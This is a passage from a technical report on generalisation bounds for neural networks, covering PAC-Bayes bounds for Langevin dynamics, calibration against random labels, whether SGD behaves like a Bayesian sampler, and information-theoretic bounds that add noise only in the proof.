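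Physicists have long used this identity. Ujváry and colleagues applied part of it to PAC-Bayes bounds in 2023. Maurer and colleagues learned of that work only after submitting their own paper.

The plot also shows how loose the bound of Harel and colleagues is. The curve starts at the initial loss L₀, and their limit on the KL is the area of the rectangle of width β and height L₀ − ℓ(β). The part of the rectangle above the curve is the amount by which the limit overestimates the KL. In the earlier toy model with 1,000 weights and a quadratic loss, ℓ(γ) = 500/(500 + γ), so the loss halves by γ = 500. At β = 60,000, only about 3% of the rectangle lies under the curve.

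The area can also stay bounded as β grows if the loss can reach zero. If a share p of the prior has zero loss, then Z is at least p at every temperature, so the area is at most ln(1/p). By the counting argument for memorising predictors, p averages at most 2⁻ⁿ over random two-class labellings, so the area for a typical random labelling grows to about n ln 2 or more. For true labels, p can be much larger if networks drawn from the prior often produce labellings of that kind.

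### An example with 8,000 images

Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1, and that weights drawn from the Gibbs posterior at β have zero training loss. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw, Maurer and colleagues obtain

true error ≤ 2(A + ln(2√n/δ))/n,

where A is the area under the curve from 0 to β. For n = 8,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 9.8. An area of 800 then gives a bound of 0.20. The factor of 2 comes from simplifying the small-kl theorem, which gives about 0.10 if one solves it exactly.

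If the loss on random labels stays near 0.5 until β = n, the area is already 4,000 by then, and the formula gives 1.00. The area keeps growing as the loss falls to zero. Since the true error on random labels is 0.5, the small-kl theorem implies that the area is at least n ln 2 − 9.8, or about 5,535, by the time the training error is zero.

The difference between the two cases arises at small β, long before the fit is perfect. In an experiment with 8,000 MNIST images, the training error on true labels fell from 0.5 at β = 0 to 0.17 at β = 500 and 0.1 at β = 1,000. If the loss equalled the error, the area under the loss curve up to β = 2,000 would be at most 435, compared with 1,000 for a loss that stayed at 0.5. Maurer and colleagues conclude more generally that good generalisation at low temperature is already visible in the training errors at high temperature.

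They believe theirs is the only bound for the Gibbs posterior that is still informative above β = n. Dziugaite and Roy computed a bound of 0.65 at β = 2n, which is a weak exception.

### Before the dynamics have mixed

The identity describes the Gibbs posterior, which training may be far from reaching. Maurer and colleagues therefore combine it with the second-law argument of Harel and colleagues. Start the weights from the prior, and let s be the share of the initial divergence from the Gibbs posterior that remains at time t:

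s = KL(pₜ, p∞)/KL(π, p∞).

The second law guarantees that s never rises. Replacing KL(pₜ, p∞) with s × (βL₀ + ln Z) in the earlier proof, and dropping a negative term, gives

KL(pₜ, π) ≤ s × βL₀ + (1 − s) × A.

At the start, s is 1 and the limit is βL₀, as in the bound of Harel and colleagues. As the dynamics mix, s falls to zero and only the area remains in the limit.

At low temperature, s has to be very small before the area helps. In the example with n = 8,000 and A = 800, an initial loss of 0.5 and β = 64,000 give βL₀ = 32,000, so each percentage point of s adds about 310 to the limit on the KL. At zero training error, the small-kl bound is 0.39 with s = 0.1, 0.13 with s = 0.01 and 0.10 with s = 0.

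Nobody can measure s for a real network, because it depends on the unknown Z. If the Gibbs posterior satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant α, s is at most exp(−2αt/β), but this bound shrinks slowly. Maurer and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 5, so α is at most 1/25 if the loss is flat in even one direction. At β = 64,000, the formula guarantees s ≤ 0.01 only after about 3.7 million units of time, or 370 million steps of size 0.01. The constant α can also shrink as β grows. Real training may mix much faster in the directions that matter, but nobody has proved that it does.

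### What SGLD can and cannot estimate

To compute the area, Maurer and colleagues train the same network at β = 0, 500 and 1,000, then keep doubling β up to 64,000. At each temperature they take a running average of the training loss and stop when a slower running average no longer falls. They then add up rectangles, each as high as the loss at the left end of its interval. Since the curve never rises as β increases, this sum is at least as large as the true area if the measured losses are not below the Gibbs averages. That is plausible when training starts from the prior, because the loss then normally falls towards its long-run level.

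Two error terms remain. The weights at the final temperature don't exactly follow the Gibbs posterior, and the bound depends on the KL divergence between their distribution and the posterior. The losses measured at the other temperatures may also differ from the Gibbs averages. The theory can control both errors if the step size is small enough.

Maurer and colleagues estimate how small it would have to be. A useful approximation should at least distinguish the Gibbs posterior at β from the one at 2β. The KL divergence between these two is at most βℓ(β). The known limit on the error from taking finite steps of size η is about 8ηdβR²/α, where d is the number of weights and R limits the curvature of the loss. The error is below βℓ(β) only if

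8ηdR²/α < ℓ(β).

Their smallest network has 392,500 weights. If R, α and the loss are all 1, the step size has to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Most of their experiments used steps of 0.01, about 30,000 times larger. The real limit is even lower, since α is probably well below 1 and the loss at low temperature is much smaller than 1.

### Calibration against random labels

Because the theory can't supply the error terms, Maurer and colleagues rescale the area with the help of a run on random labels. The method for two-class problems has four steps:

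1. Train on the true labels at every temperature and compute the area A.
2. Shuffle the labels, repeat the training with the same settings and compute the area Ā.
3. Find the smallest factor r for which the bound for random labels, with rĀ as the KL, is at least 0.5 at every temperature.
4. Use rA as the KL in the bound for the true labels.

The procedure uses no test data. In the published experiments r was between 0.08 and 0.89, so the calibration always reduced the estimated KL and made the bound smaller.

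The table shows results for n = 8,000 training images at β = 8n = 64,000. The MNIST task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the CIFAR-10 task is to separate animals from vehicles. LeNet-5 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, and the others are fully connected.

| Data and network | Calibration factor r | Test error | Calibrated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 5.0% | 8.6% |
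| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 5.5% | 13.1% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 17.2% | 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 17.8% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 9.0% | 20.3% |

These bounds are much closer to the test error than those of Harel and colleagues, which would be far above 1 at the same temperature. In the runs with two hidden layers, the training error on random labels fell to about 0.1 or less at β = 64,000, and the bound correctly stayed above 0.5.

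The bounds at β = 1,000 also ranked the three networks on each dataset in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. This supports the idea that the high-temperature runs contain the relevant information, but there were only six networks, and two of the differences in test error were below one percentage point.

Calibration greatly changes the bound for some networks. Assuming LeNet-5 had zero training error, its bound of 3.8% corresponds to an area of about 3,700 before calibration. Without the calibration factor of 0.08, the bound would have been about 37%.

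Maurer and colleagues need two assumptions to treat the calibrated number as a bound. One is that the PAC-Bayes theorem is tight for random labels. The theorem implies only that the KL of the random-label run is at least large enough to bring the bound up to 0.5. At the temperature that determines r, rĀ equals this minimum, but the true KL may be larger, in which case r is too small. For example, if the training error on 8,000 random labels never falls below 0.4, a KL of 151 is enough to bring the bound to 0.5. The true KL could be many times that, since the weights can move far from the prior without fitting many more random labels. LeNet-5 did poorly on random labels and has the smallest factor in the table, so its bound is the most likely to be affected.

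The other assumption is that the true KL divergences for real and random labels have the same ratio as the two estimated areas. The argument is that the inputs and the network are identical in both runs, so the errors of SGLD should affect both similarly. Maurer and colleagues also sketch a justification for Bayesian linear regression, where the KL and the area are each the sum of a constant that depends on the labels and a term that doesn't depend on them and grows with the logarithm of β. At very low temperature the growing term dominates, so both ratios approach 1. But when the ratio is 1, the areas no longer distinguish true labels from random ones, so the justification doesn't cover the case in which the method is useful.

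The calibration has some empirical support. For networks with two hidden layers, the factor varied little over ten random seeds, at 0.75 ± 0.02 on MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Experiments on SVHN, with a different bounded loss, and with full gradients instead of batches gave similar results. In every case Maurer and colleagues tried, the calibrated value was above the test error. This makes it a good predictor of an upper limit on the test error, but not a guarantee like the one the PAC-Bayes theorem gives. They call the tightness of the calibrated bounds a purely experimental finding.

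### Networks trained to have a small bound

Maurer and colleagues also ran their method on the full ten-class MNIST dataset, to compare it with networks trained to have a small PAC-Bayes bound. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, train a distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights. For example, each weight can have its own Gaussian, and gradient descent adjusts the means and variances. They minimise a PAC-Bayes bound with a smooth loss in place of the 0-1 error. After training, they compute a bound on the 0-1 error, which they call a risk certificate.

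They compare three training objectives. The "classic" one comes from the square-root bound, and the "quadratic" and "lambda" objectives come from tighter approximations to the small-kl bound. They also include Bayes by Backprop, an earlier method by Charles Blundell and colleagues that gives the KL less weight during training.

The table shows the comparison by Maurer and colleagues. Each cell gives the test error, then the bound. All the methods use priors that don't depend on the data.

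| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic objective | 9.2% / 31.6% | 5.1% / 21.7% |
| Lambda objective | 7.3% / 32.8% | 4.0% / 22.0% |
| Classic objective | 14.1% / 33.0% | 8.7% / 22.8% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2.9% / 55.2% | 1.5% / 36.5% |
| SGLD with the area bound | 3.4% / 24.7% | 1.8% / 20.3% |

The area method gives the smallest bounds, 0.247 and 0.2025, without changing the training objective to suit the bound. The three PAC-Bayes objectives have test errors two to five times higher, because keeping the KL small during training prevents a close fit. Bayes by Backprop fits about as well as SGLD, but its bounds are much weaker. The area method's bounds are still 7 and 11 times the measured test errors, a much wider margin than in the two-class experiments.

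The figures in the table also come with different guarantees. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues know the prior and the posterior exactly, so they can calculate the KL divergence between them. They estimate the training error by sampling weights and add a margin for the sampling error. Their certificates therefore hold with a stated probability, whereas the validity of Maurer and colleagues' figures depends on how closely SGLD approximates the Gibbs posterior. On the convolutional network, Maurer and colleagues' figure is only 1.4 percentage points better than the best certificate from a PAC-Bayes objective, and an error in the estimated KL could easily cancel that advantage.

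The comparison also leaves out the other kind of prior that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested. They trained the centre of the prior by ordinary SGD on one part of the sample and computed the certificate on the rest. The PAC-Bayes theorem then holds without a privacy argument or an assumption about convergence, but this leaves fewer examples for computing the certificate.

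## Whether SGD behaves like Langevin dynamics

The bounds for Langevin dynamics depend on its Gaussian noise, while the only noise in ordinary SGD comes from the choice of batches. Whether the bounds can be extended to SGD depends on the inverse temperature β that would match the batch noise, and on whether the two kinds of noise affect the weights similarly.

### Converting batch noise into a temperature

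Let C be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single training examples at the current weights. A batch of b examples averages b such gradients, so its gradient has covariance C/b, and a step of size η multiplies this by η². In one step, SGD therefore adds noise with covariance (η²/b)·C, while discretised Langevin dynamics adds noise with covariance (2η/β)·I, where I is the identity matrix. If C were equal to c·I, meaning that every coordinate had variance c and no two were correlated, the two would agree at

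β = 2b/(ηc).

With b = 128 and η = 0.1, a variance of 1 in every coordinate gives β ≈ 2,600, and a variance of 10⁻⁶ gives β ≈ 2.6 billion. The table shows the time-independent bound of Harel and colleagues at these values of β, for a two-class problem with n = 60,000 and a network with a million weights.

| Variance per coordinate | Total variance | Equivalent β | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
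| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.04n | 0.12 |
| 0.043 | 43,000 | n | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 43n | 3.9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 43,000n | 122 |

For the top row, the gradient of a typical example would have to lie 1,000 away from the average gradient. The bottom row matches the worked example for the path bounds, where single-example gradients had a squared norm of 1. Real gradients vary with the architecture and during training, but the bound beats guessing only if the total variance exceeds about 59,000.

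### Where the batch noise is missing

In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Samuel Smith and Quoc Le state that SGD would follow a Langevin equation exactly if C were constant and proportional to the identity. Neither condition holds for a neural network.

C is an average of n rank-one matrices, each built from the difference between one example's gradient and the average gradient. These n differences sum to zero, so batches can add noise along at most n − 1 independent directions. The CIFAR-10 network of Zhang and colleagues had 1.65 million weights and 50,000 training images, so at any given moment SGD adds no noise along at least about 97% of the directions, and the equivalent β along those directions is infinite.

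This matters for the KL divergence because a random initialisation spreads the weights in every direction, weight decay shrinks that spread, and only noise can restore it. Suppose the noiseless directions stayed the same throughout training and the loss were flat along them. With a weight decay of 0.0005 and 10,000 steps of size 0.1, the spread would shrink by a factor of 0.61, adding about 0.18 to the KL per direction. For 1.6 million directions the total is about 290,000, nearly six times the number of training images. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) concludes that a continuous model of SGD has to reproduce the shape of the noise, particularly for a finite training set.

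Even full rank doesn't guarantee that the stationary distribution has a density, because SGD chooses among a finite number of batches. Take a single weight and two examples with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², and let SGD use one example per step. With a step size of 2/3, each step replaces θ with θ/3 + 2/3 or θ/3 − 2/3. The stationary distribution then lies on a Cantor set, which is what remains of the interval from −1 to 1 after repeatedly removing the middle third of every remaining piece. This set has zero total length, so the distribution has no density and its KL divergence from any Gaussian prior is infinite. With a step size of 0.01, however, the distribution is close to the Gaussian with variance 0.005 that the conversion formula predicts.

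C also shrinks as the network fits its training data. For the cross-entropy loss, each example's gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, so it approaches zero as the predictions become perfect. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Mori and colleagues in which the noise variance was proportional to the loss. If that relationship holds, the equivalent β rises 230-fold as the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.01.

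The bound of Harel and colleagues for noise proportional to L + α doesn't help. If the network can fit every example exactly, batch noise corresponds to α = 0, which makes the bound infinite. Azizian and colleagues also cite a result by Stephan Wojtowytsch for a continuous model of SGD. If the noise vanishes on a connected set of perfect solutions, the stationary distribution concentrates on that set. The KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is then infinite too.

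### SGD as a Bayesian sampler near a minimum

The best-known argument for the likeness concerns the end of training, when SGD with a constant step size moves around a minimum. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, assume that the batch noise is Gaussian, that C is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small enough for a continuous-time model, and that the loss is quadratic with curvature matrix A. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. Its covariance Σ satisfies

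ΣA + AΣ = (η/b)·C.

When C = c·I, the solution is Σ = A⁻¹/β with the β of the conversion formula, exactly as for Langevin dynamics.

Mandt and colleagues show that SGD best approximates sampling from the Bayesian posterior, which is the Gibbs posterior at β = n, when the step size is 2b/(n c̄). Here c̄ is the average gradient variance per coordinate. With b = 128, n = 60,000 and c̄ = 10⁻⁶, this step size is about 4,300, or 43,000 times the 0.1 used above. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so a step this large would work only on an extremely flat loss. With gradients this small and an ordinary step size, SGD stays far closer to the minimum than a sample from the Bayesian posterior would.

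The tests of the theory used two linear regressions and a logistic regression. The table gives the KL divergence between the distribution of the weights and the Bayesian posterior. "Preconditioned" SGD multiplies each gradient by a matrix proportional to C⁻¹, which evens out the noise.

| Data | Inputs | Examples | SGD, best step size | Preconditioned SGD | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 11 | 4,898 | 18.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
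| Protein structure | 8 | 45,730 | 1,000.9 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Skin segmentation | 3 | 245,057 | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.91 |

Plain SGD is a poor sampler on the protein data, where the KL divergence is 1,000 even though there are only eight inputs. Preconditioning with C⁻¹ fixes this, but C⁻¹ exists only if C has full rank, which is impossible for a network with more weights than examples. In that case, Mandt and colleagues suggest adding a little Gaussian noise, which turns SGD into a form of SGLD.

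Their equation also shows that SGD stops resembling Langevin dynamics when C has a realistic shape. If the data come from the model itself and n is large, C equals A near the best weights, and the solution is Σ = (η/2b)·I. SGD then spreads the weights equally in all directions, however steep the loss is, whereas Langevin dynamics spreads them with variance 1/(βa) along a direction of curvature a. Equating the two variances gives β = 2b/(ηa). For b = 128 and η = 0.1, β is about 2,600 where the curvature is 1 and 2.6 million where it is 0.001, so no single temperature describes SGD's distribution. Momentum doesn't change this, because it alters only the scale of Σ. With the common momentum coefficient of 0.9, β is ten times lower in every direction.

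### Continuous models that keep the shape of the noise

Many researchers instead use a stochastic differential equation (SDE) that lets the noise depend on the weights:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √((η/b)·C(θ)) dW.

Researchers still model SGD with this equation. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026), for example, uses it with a step size that changes over time.

Earlier proofs that SGD follows this stochastic differential equation held only for unrealistically small step sizes, at which plain gradient descent is also a valid model, as *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) points out. *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021) therefore tested the equation at the step sizes engineers use.

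Simulating the SDE directly would require the full gradient and C at many tiny steps. Li, Malladi and Arora avoid this by combining the gradients of two independent batches, with weights (1 + √(2m − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2m − 1))/2, and taking a step of size η/m. The weights sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares sum to m, so the noise variance is m times larger. Together, m of these steps have the same average gradient and noise as one SGD step. With m = 1 the method is SGD, and as m grows it approaches the SDE.

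The experiments used a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with values of m up to 32. At a batch size of 128 and a step size of 0.8, the method quickly converged to a limit that matched SGD. At a batch size of 1,024 and a step size of 6.4, it converged to a different trajectory, so the SDE no longer described SGD.

The average squared length of an SGD step is η²(|∇L|² + V/b), where η is the learning rate, b is the batch size and V is the total variance of the single-example gradients. The noise in the SDE accounts only for the V/b term. The |∇L|² term becomes important when the batch is so large that the batch noise is no stronger than the gradient, and the SDE can then approximate SGD poorly. For networks with normalisation layers, Li, Malladi and Arora prove that if |∇L|² exceeds V/b in the long run, SGD and the SDE differ by a factor of more than √2 in at least one of the squared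 weight norm, the squared gradient norm and the noise variance.

In another experiment, Li, Malladi and Arora replaced the batch noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance at every step. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for gradient descent without noise at the same step sizes. So the fact that batch noise isn't Gaussian made little difference to accuracy. But the added noise had covariance C(θ), which varies with the weights and has low rank, so the experiment supports the SDE and not Langevin dynamics. They also cite earlier work by Xiang Cheng and colleagues, in which changing the covariance of the noise changed the test accuracy.

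In their 2025 paper on Markov algorithms, Dupuis and colleagues describe the approximation of discrete training by continuous processes as still largely disputed, and say that the existing justifications cover special settings, such as small step sizes.

### Where SGD ends up in the long run

Azizian and colleagues analyse the discrete algorithm directly to find which minima it visits most often after unlimited training. They prove that, for small step sizes, the long-run probability of being near a given group of minima is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η), where E is an "energy" that depends on the loss and the noise. This resembles a Gibbs distribution with the step size as its temperature. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, E is 2L/σ² up to a constant. Setting σ² = c/b gives exp(−2bL/(ηc)), so β is again 2b/(ηc).

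For other kinds of noise, the energy is no longer proportional to the loss, and SGD may favour a minimum that isn't the deepest. Azizian and colleagues analyse noise that is proportional to the loss and stronger along steep directions. In one dimension, the energy barrier to leaving a valley is proportional to ln(L at the edge/L at the bottom), divided by the curvature. With a loss of 1 at the edge, lowering the bottom from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the barrier, and so does halving the curvature. With constant Gaussian noise, lowering the bottom by the same amount would raise the barrier by only 1%.

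The theorem requires noise in every direction at every point, which SGD lacks when the weights outnumber the examples. It also describes behaviour over unlimited time, but the time needed to move between valleys grows exponentially in 1/η. Azizian and colleagues don't simply borrow the known results on SGLD with β proportional to 1/η, because the process converges so slowly at such a low temperature that the errors from finite steps build up beyond control. They hope estimates of the energies will help explain how SGD generalises, but nobody has these estimates for a real network.

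SGD and Langevin dynamics can behave differently even within one connected valley of minima. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) describes a result for an SDE model of SGD whose noise covariance is based on the curvature of the loss. In this model, SGD reaches the valley, then moves along it towards lower total curvature and settles in the flattest region. Langevin dynamics spreads over the whole valley, with a density proportional to the prior divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures across the valley. For example, if the valley has one steep direction, with curvature 4 at one end and 1 at the other, and the prior is the same at both ends, Langevin dynamics spends only twice as much time per unit of length at the flatter end.

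### Training without batch noise

A network trained without batch noise can generalise about as well as one trained with SGD, which suggests that batch noise is not the reason SGD generalises. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 images at every step. It reached 95.68% accuracy on new images, comparable to a well-tuned SGD baseline. Both methods used random changes to the images (data augmentation). When Geiping and colleagues removed these as well, so that training had no random steps, the accuracy was still above 95%.

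Full-batch training with the usual settings does much worse. To avoid this, Geiping and colleagues needed more training steps, strict gradient clipping and a penalty on gradient norms. Networks trained with the usual settings also fitted the training data poorly, so the 75.5% that gradient descent reached in Li, Malladi and Arora's experiment may partly reflect incomplete training.

The penalty comes from a calculation of what finite steps do on average. To a good approximation, SGD with step size η follows the gradient of a modified loss,

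L + (η/4) × (average squared norm of the batch gradients) = L + (η/4)(|∇L|² + V/b).

Full-batch gradient descent has only the |∇L|² term, so batch noise adds a penalty of ηV/(4b), where V measures how much the gradients differ between examples. With batch size b = 128 and learning rate η = 0.1, the penalty is 0.0002 if V is 1 and 0.2 if V is 1,000. A deterministic algorithm can include this penalty explicitly.

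The experiment by Geiping and colleagues shows that a network trained without any noise can do about as well as one trained by SGD. Without noise, the path bounds and the time-independent bound for Langevin dynamics are infinite. The experiment doesn't show that batch noise is irrelevant in ordinary SGD, since they had to replace its effects by other means.

### Comparing the trained networks with Bayesian samples

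SGD might still find the same functions as a Bayesian sampler even if its weights move differently. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training between 10,000 and a million networks for each setting. They used two-class problems, including versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and normally stopped each run as soon as the training error was zero. They defined each network's function as the labels it gave to a set of test inputs, and counted how often each function appeared.

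For comparison, Mingard and colleagues estimated how often the same functions would appear if one drew random weights from the prior and kept only the networks with zero training error. Sampling directly would take far too long, so they used Gaussian processes, which describe very wide networks. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and variants of SGD. Among functions with zero training error, the Bayesian probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the few functions with high probability had low test error. They conclude that networks generalise well mainly because random weights tend to produce simple functions, and that SGD adds only smaller corrections.

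This kind of similarity could be enough for a PAC-Bayes bound. If the functions that fit the training sample have total prior probability p, the Bayesian distribution has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the prior. If SGD finds every function at most r times as often as the Bayesian procedure, its KL divergence is at most ln(1/p) + ln r. An r of 1,000 adds only 6.9, which is negligible when divided by tens of thousands of examples.

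The experiments can't establish such an r. A network's labels on a test set describe it only partly, and treating networks that give the same labels as the same network can only reduce the measured divergence. The results also don't support an explanation based on temperature, because the comparison corresponds to a Gibbs posterior for the 0-1 error at infinite β.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, compared SGD with sampling at finite temperatures. They sampled using a form of Langevin dynamics with momentum, which becomes ordinary SGD with momentum when the added noise is zero, and averaged each prediction over many sampled networks. Their temperature T corresponds to β = n/T in this report's notation.

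For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian setting T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single network trained by SGD. Predictions were much better than at T = 1 when T was below 1/10 (β above 10n), and they were still better than the SGD network's at T = 0.0001 (β = 500 million). For a text classifier trained on film reviews, results were best with β between about 5n and 100n. In that range, the bound of Harel and colleagues is at least 1.3 for two classes. For ten classes, it is at least 3.4 at β = 10n.

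Researchers disagree about the cause of this "cold posterior effect". Wenzel and colleagues checked their sampler and found it accurate, but Pavel Izmailov and colleagues later suggested that inaccurate sampling was largely responsible. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) showed that careful selection of the training data, data augmentation and the choice of prior can each produce the effect alone. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect occurs only if the Bayesian posterior underfits the data. If a better prior or likelihood removes the effect, networks could do well at β = n, but this wouldn't raise the temperature of ordinary SGD.

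The results of Wenzel and Mingard are compatible. Both suggest that SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler only at very low temperature, where the sampler fits the data almost perfectly and the choice among well-fitting functions depends on the prior.

### The dispute over singular learning theory

The same question arises for singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe. The theory covers models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same function. Watanabe proved that the generalisation error of the Bayesian posterior depends on the real log canonical threshold, λ, which measures how quickly the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the permitted loss goes to zero. For a regular model, λ is half the number of weights, but it can be much smaller for a singular model.

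At β = n, the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior is roughly λ(ln n − 1) for large n. With λ = 100 and n = 60,000, this is about 1,000, which gives a bound of 0.09 on the generalisation gap, far below Harel and colleagues' bound of 0.59.

In online discussions of the theory, critics objected that these theorems describe an average over the posterior, and that nobody had shown that training finds weights with low λ. Defenders replied that this average is a reasonable definition of generalisation for a Bayesian predictor, but agreed that the link to SGD was an open problem.

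Researchers also disagreed about whether SGD's long-run distribution is close to a Gibbs posterior. Some argued that it is, because the batch noise probably varies negligibly with the weights. Others replied that uneven noise would push the weights away from noisy regions and lead to a different distribution. The experiments in which the noise variance is proportional to the loss support this view.

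One participant also used essentially the conversion above to derive the step size at which SGD would match the Bayesian posterior for a large language model, and found that it disagreed badly with the step sizes engineers use. The step size of 4,300 in the formula of Mandt and colleagues shows the same mismatch. Watanabe's theorems may still describe networks trained by SGD, but proving this would need an argument that doesn't rely on SGD's likeness to Langevin dynamics.

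## Bounds for SGD itself

Other bounds keep the KL divergence finite without changing SGD or treating it as Langevin dynamics. Some add noise only in the proof, and others use the randomness of the starting weights.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compare the real run with an imaginary noisy copy. At each step the copy makes the same update as the real run and then adds Gaussian noise εₖ with variance σ² in every direction:

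θ̃ₖ₊₁ = θ̃ₖ − η gₖ + εₖ.

The gradient gₖ is the one that SGD computed at its own weights, so the copy never reacts to its noise. After T steps the copy is at θ_T + ξ, where θ_T is the final point of the real run and ξ is Gaussian with variance Tσ² per direction. Adding and subtracting the losses at the noisy weights gives

gap of θ_T = gap of (θ_T + ξ) + (rise in training loss caused by ξ) − (rise in true loss caused by ξ).

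The gap here is the true loss minus the training loss, averaged over samples and training runs. The flatness term is the difference between how much noise added to the final weights raises the true loss and how much it raises the training loss. It is small if those weights lie in a flat region, where noise hardly changes either loss.

The noisy weights have a density, so their generalisation gap has a finite bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is √(I/(2n)), where I is the mutual information between the noisy weights and the sample of n examples. I is also the average KL divergence of the posterior from a prior equal to the average of the posteriors over all possible samples. The bound is therefore a PAC-Bayes bound without the confidence term, and it holds only on average over samples.

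Neu and colleagues bound I one step at a time. The copy and the prior both add Gaussian noise of variance σ², so a step adds at most η²/(2σ²) times the average squared distance between their gradients. That distance has two sources. One is the variance V, the squared distance between the batch gradient and the gradient of the true loss. The other is the sensitivity Γ, which measures how much the gradient of the true loss changes when the accumulated noise moves the weights. Γ appears because the copy's position doesn't reveal where SGD computed its gradient. The result is

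average gap ≤ √((η²/(nσ²)) Σ(V + Γ)) + |flatness term|.

The square root is the path term. The imaginary noise is as strong as SGLD's noise at an inverse temperature of 2η/σ². A larger σ shrinks the variance part of the path term and usually raises the flatness term. The imaginary noise doesn't affect training and the bound holds for every σ at once, so one can choose the σ that gives the smallest bound. With SGLD, one has to choose the noise level before training, and the noise makes the fit worse.

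The sensitivity makes this bound useless for long training. If the loss is quadratic with curvatures aᵢ, Γ at step k is kσ² Σaᵢ². The σ² then cancels, and the path term is at least about ηT√(Σaᵢ²/(2n)) at any noise level. This lower bound is 9.1 for n = 60,000 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, with ten directions of curvature 10 and no curvature elsewhere.

The rates that Neu and colleagues derive for smooth losses are consistent with this. One pass through the data with small batches and a step size of order 1/n gives a bound of order n^(−1/3). Taking √n steps of size 1/√n with batches of √n examples gives n^(−1/2). Both runs last only about one unit of time, compared with 100 in the example. With small batches and a step size of η = 1/√n, a common choice in theoretical work, the bound does not shrink as n grows.

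### Choosing the size of the noise

Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed the sensitivity by comparing each batch gradient with one fixed vector per step, the gradient averaged over all samples and training runs. They call the average squared distance from this vector the gradient dispersion, D. They also assume that the noise does not lower the true loss, so only the rise in training loss remains in the flatness term. For small noise this rise is Tσ²H/2, where H is the sum of the curvatures of the loss over all directions. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives

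average gap ≤ √((η²/(4nσ²)) ΣD) + Tσ²H/2.

At the best σ the path term is twice the flatness term, and the bound becomes

average gap ≤ (3/2) × (η² T H ΣD/(4n))^(1/3).

In the example above, H is 100. If D is 0.01 at every step, the path term is 0.35, the flatness term is 0.17 and the bound is 0.52. The best noise corresponds to β ≈ 58,000, which is almost n, so the trained network has to tolerate roughly the noise of ordinary Bayesian sampling. This noise is added only to the final weights, and only in the proof. If H were 1, the bound would be 0.11.

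Wang and Mao estimated their bound for a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and for AlexNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The estimates followed the measured gap as the width of the network or the share of random labels changed. With many random labels, D fell at first, rose as memorisation began and training and test accuracy moved apart, and then fell again.

They also trained networks to keep the flatness term small by averaging the loss over a few noisy copies of the weights. This raised the test accuracy of a VGG-16 network from 93.7% to 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.2% to 75.1% on CIFAR-100. The improvement is evidence that flatness matters for generalisation, but it doesn't test the size of the bound.

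The path term can grow while the generalisation gap shrinks. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. Smaller batches reduced the measured gap but increased Wang and Mao's bound, because their gradients are noisier. Neu and colleagues had already noted that their own bound improves with batch size, although in practice larger batches seem to generalise worse. They add that their analysis doesn't explain why SGD reaches solutions that generalise.

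### Noise that does not accumulate

In both bounds the flatness term grows with the number of steps, T, because the copy keeps the noise from every step. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, instead use a construction they call T2pm-SGD, in which imaginary weights θₖ + εₖ carry only the noise from the current step. The noise then raises the loss by σ²H/2, without the factor T.

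For a loss of size at most c₀, they state the bound

average gap ≤ |flatness term| + (c₀c₁/n) √(Σ 2δη/σ²),

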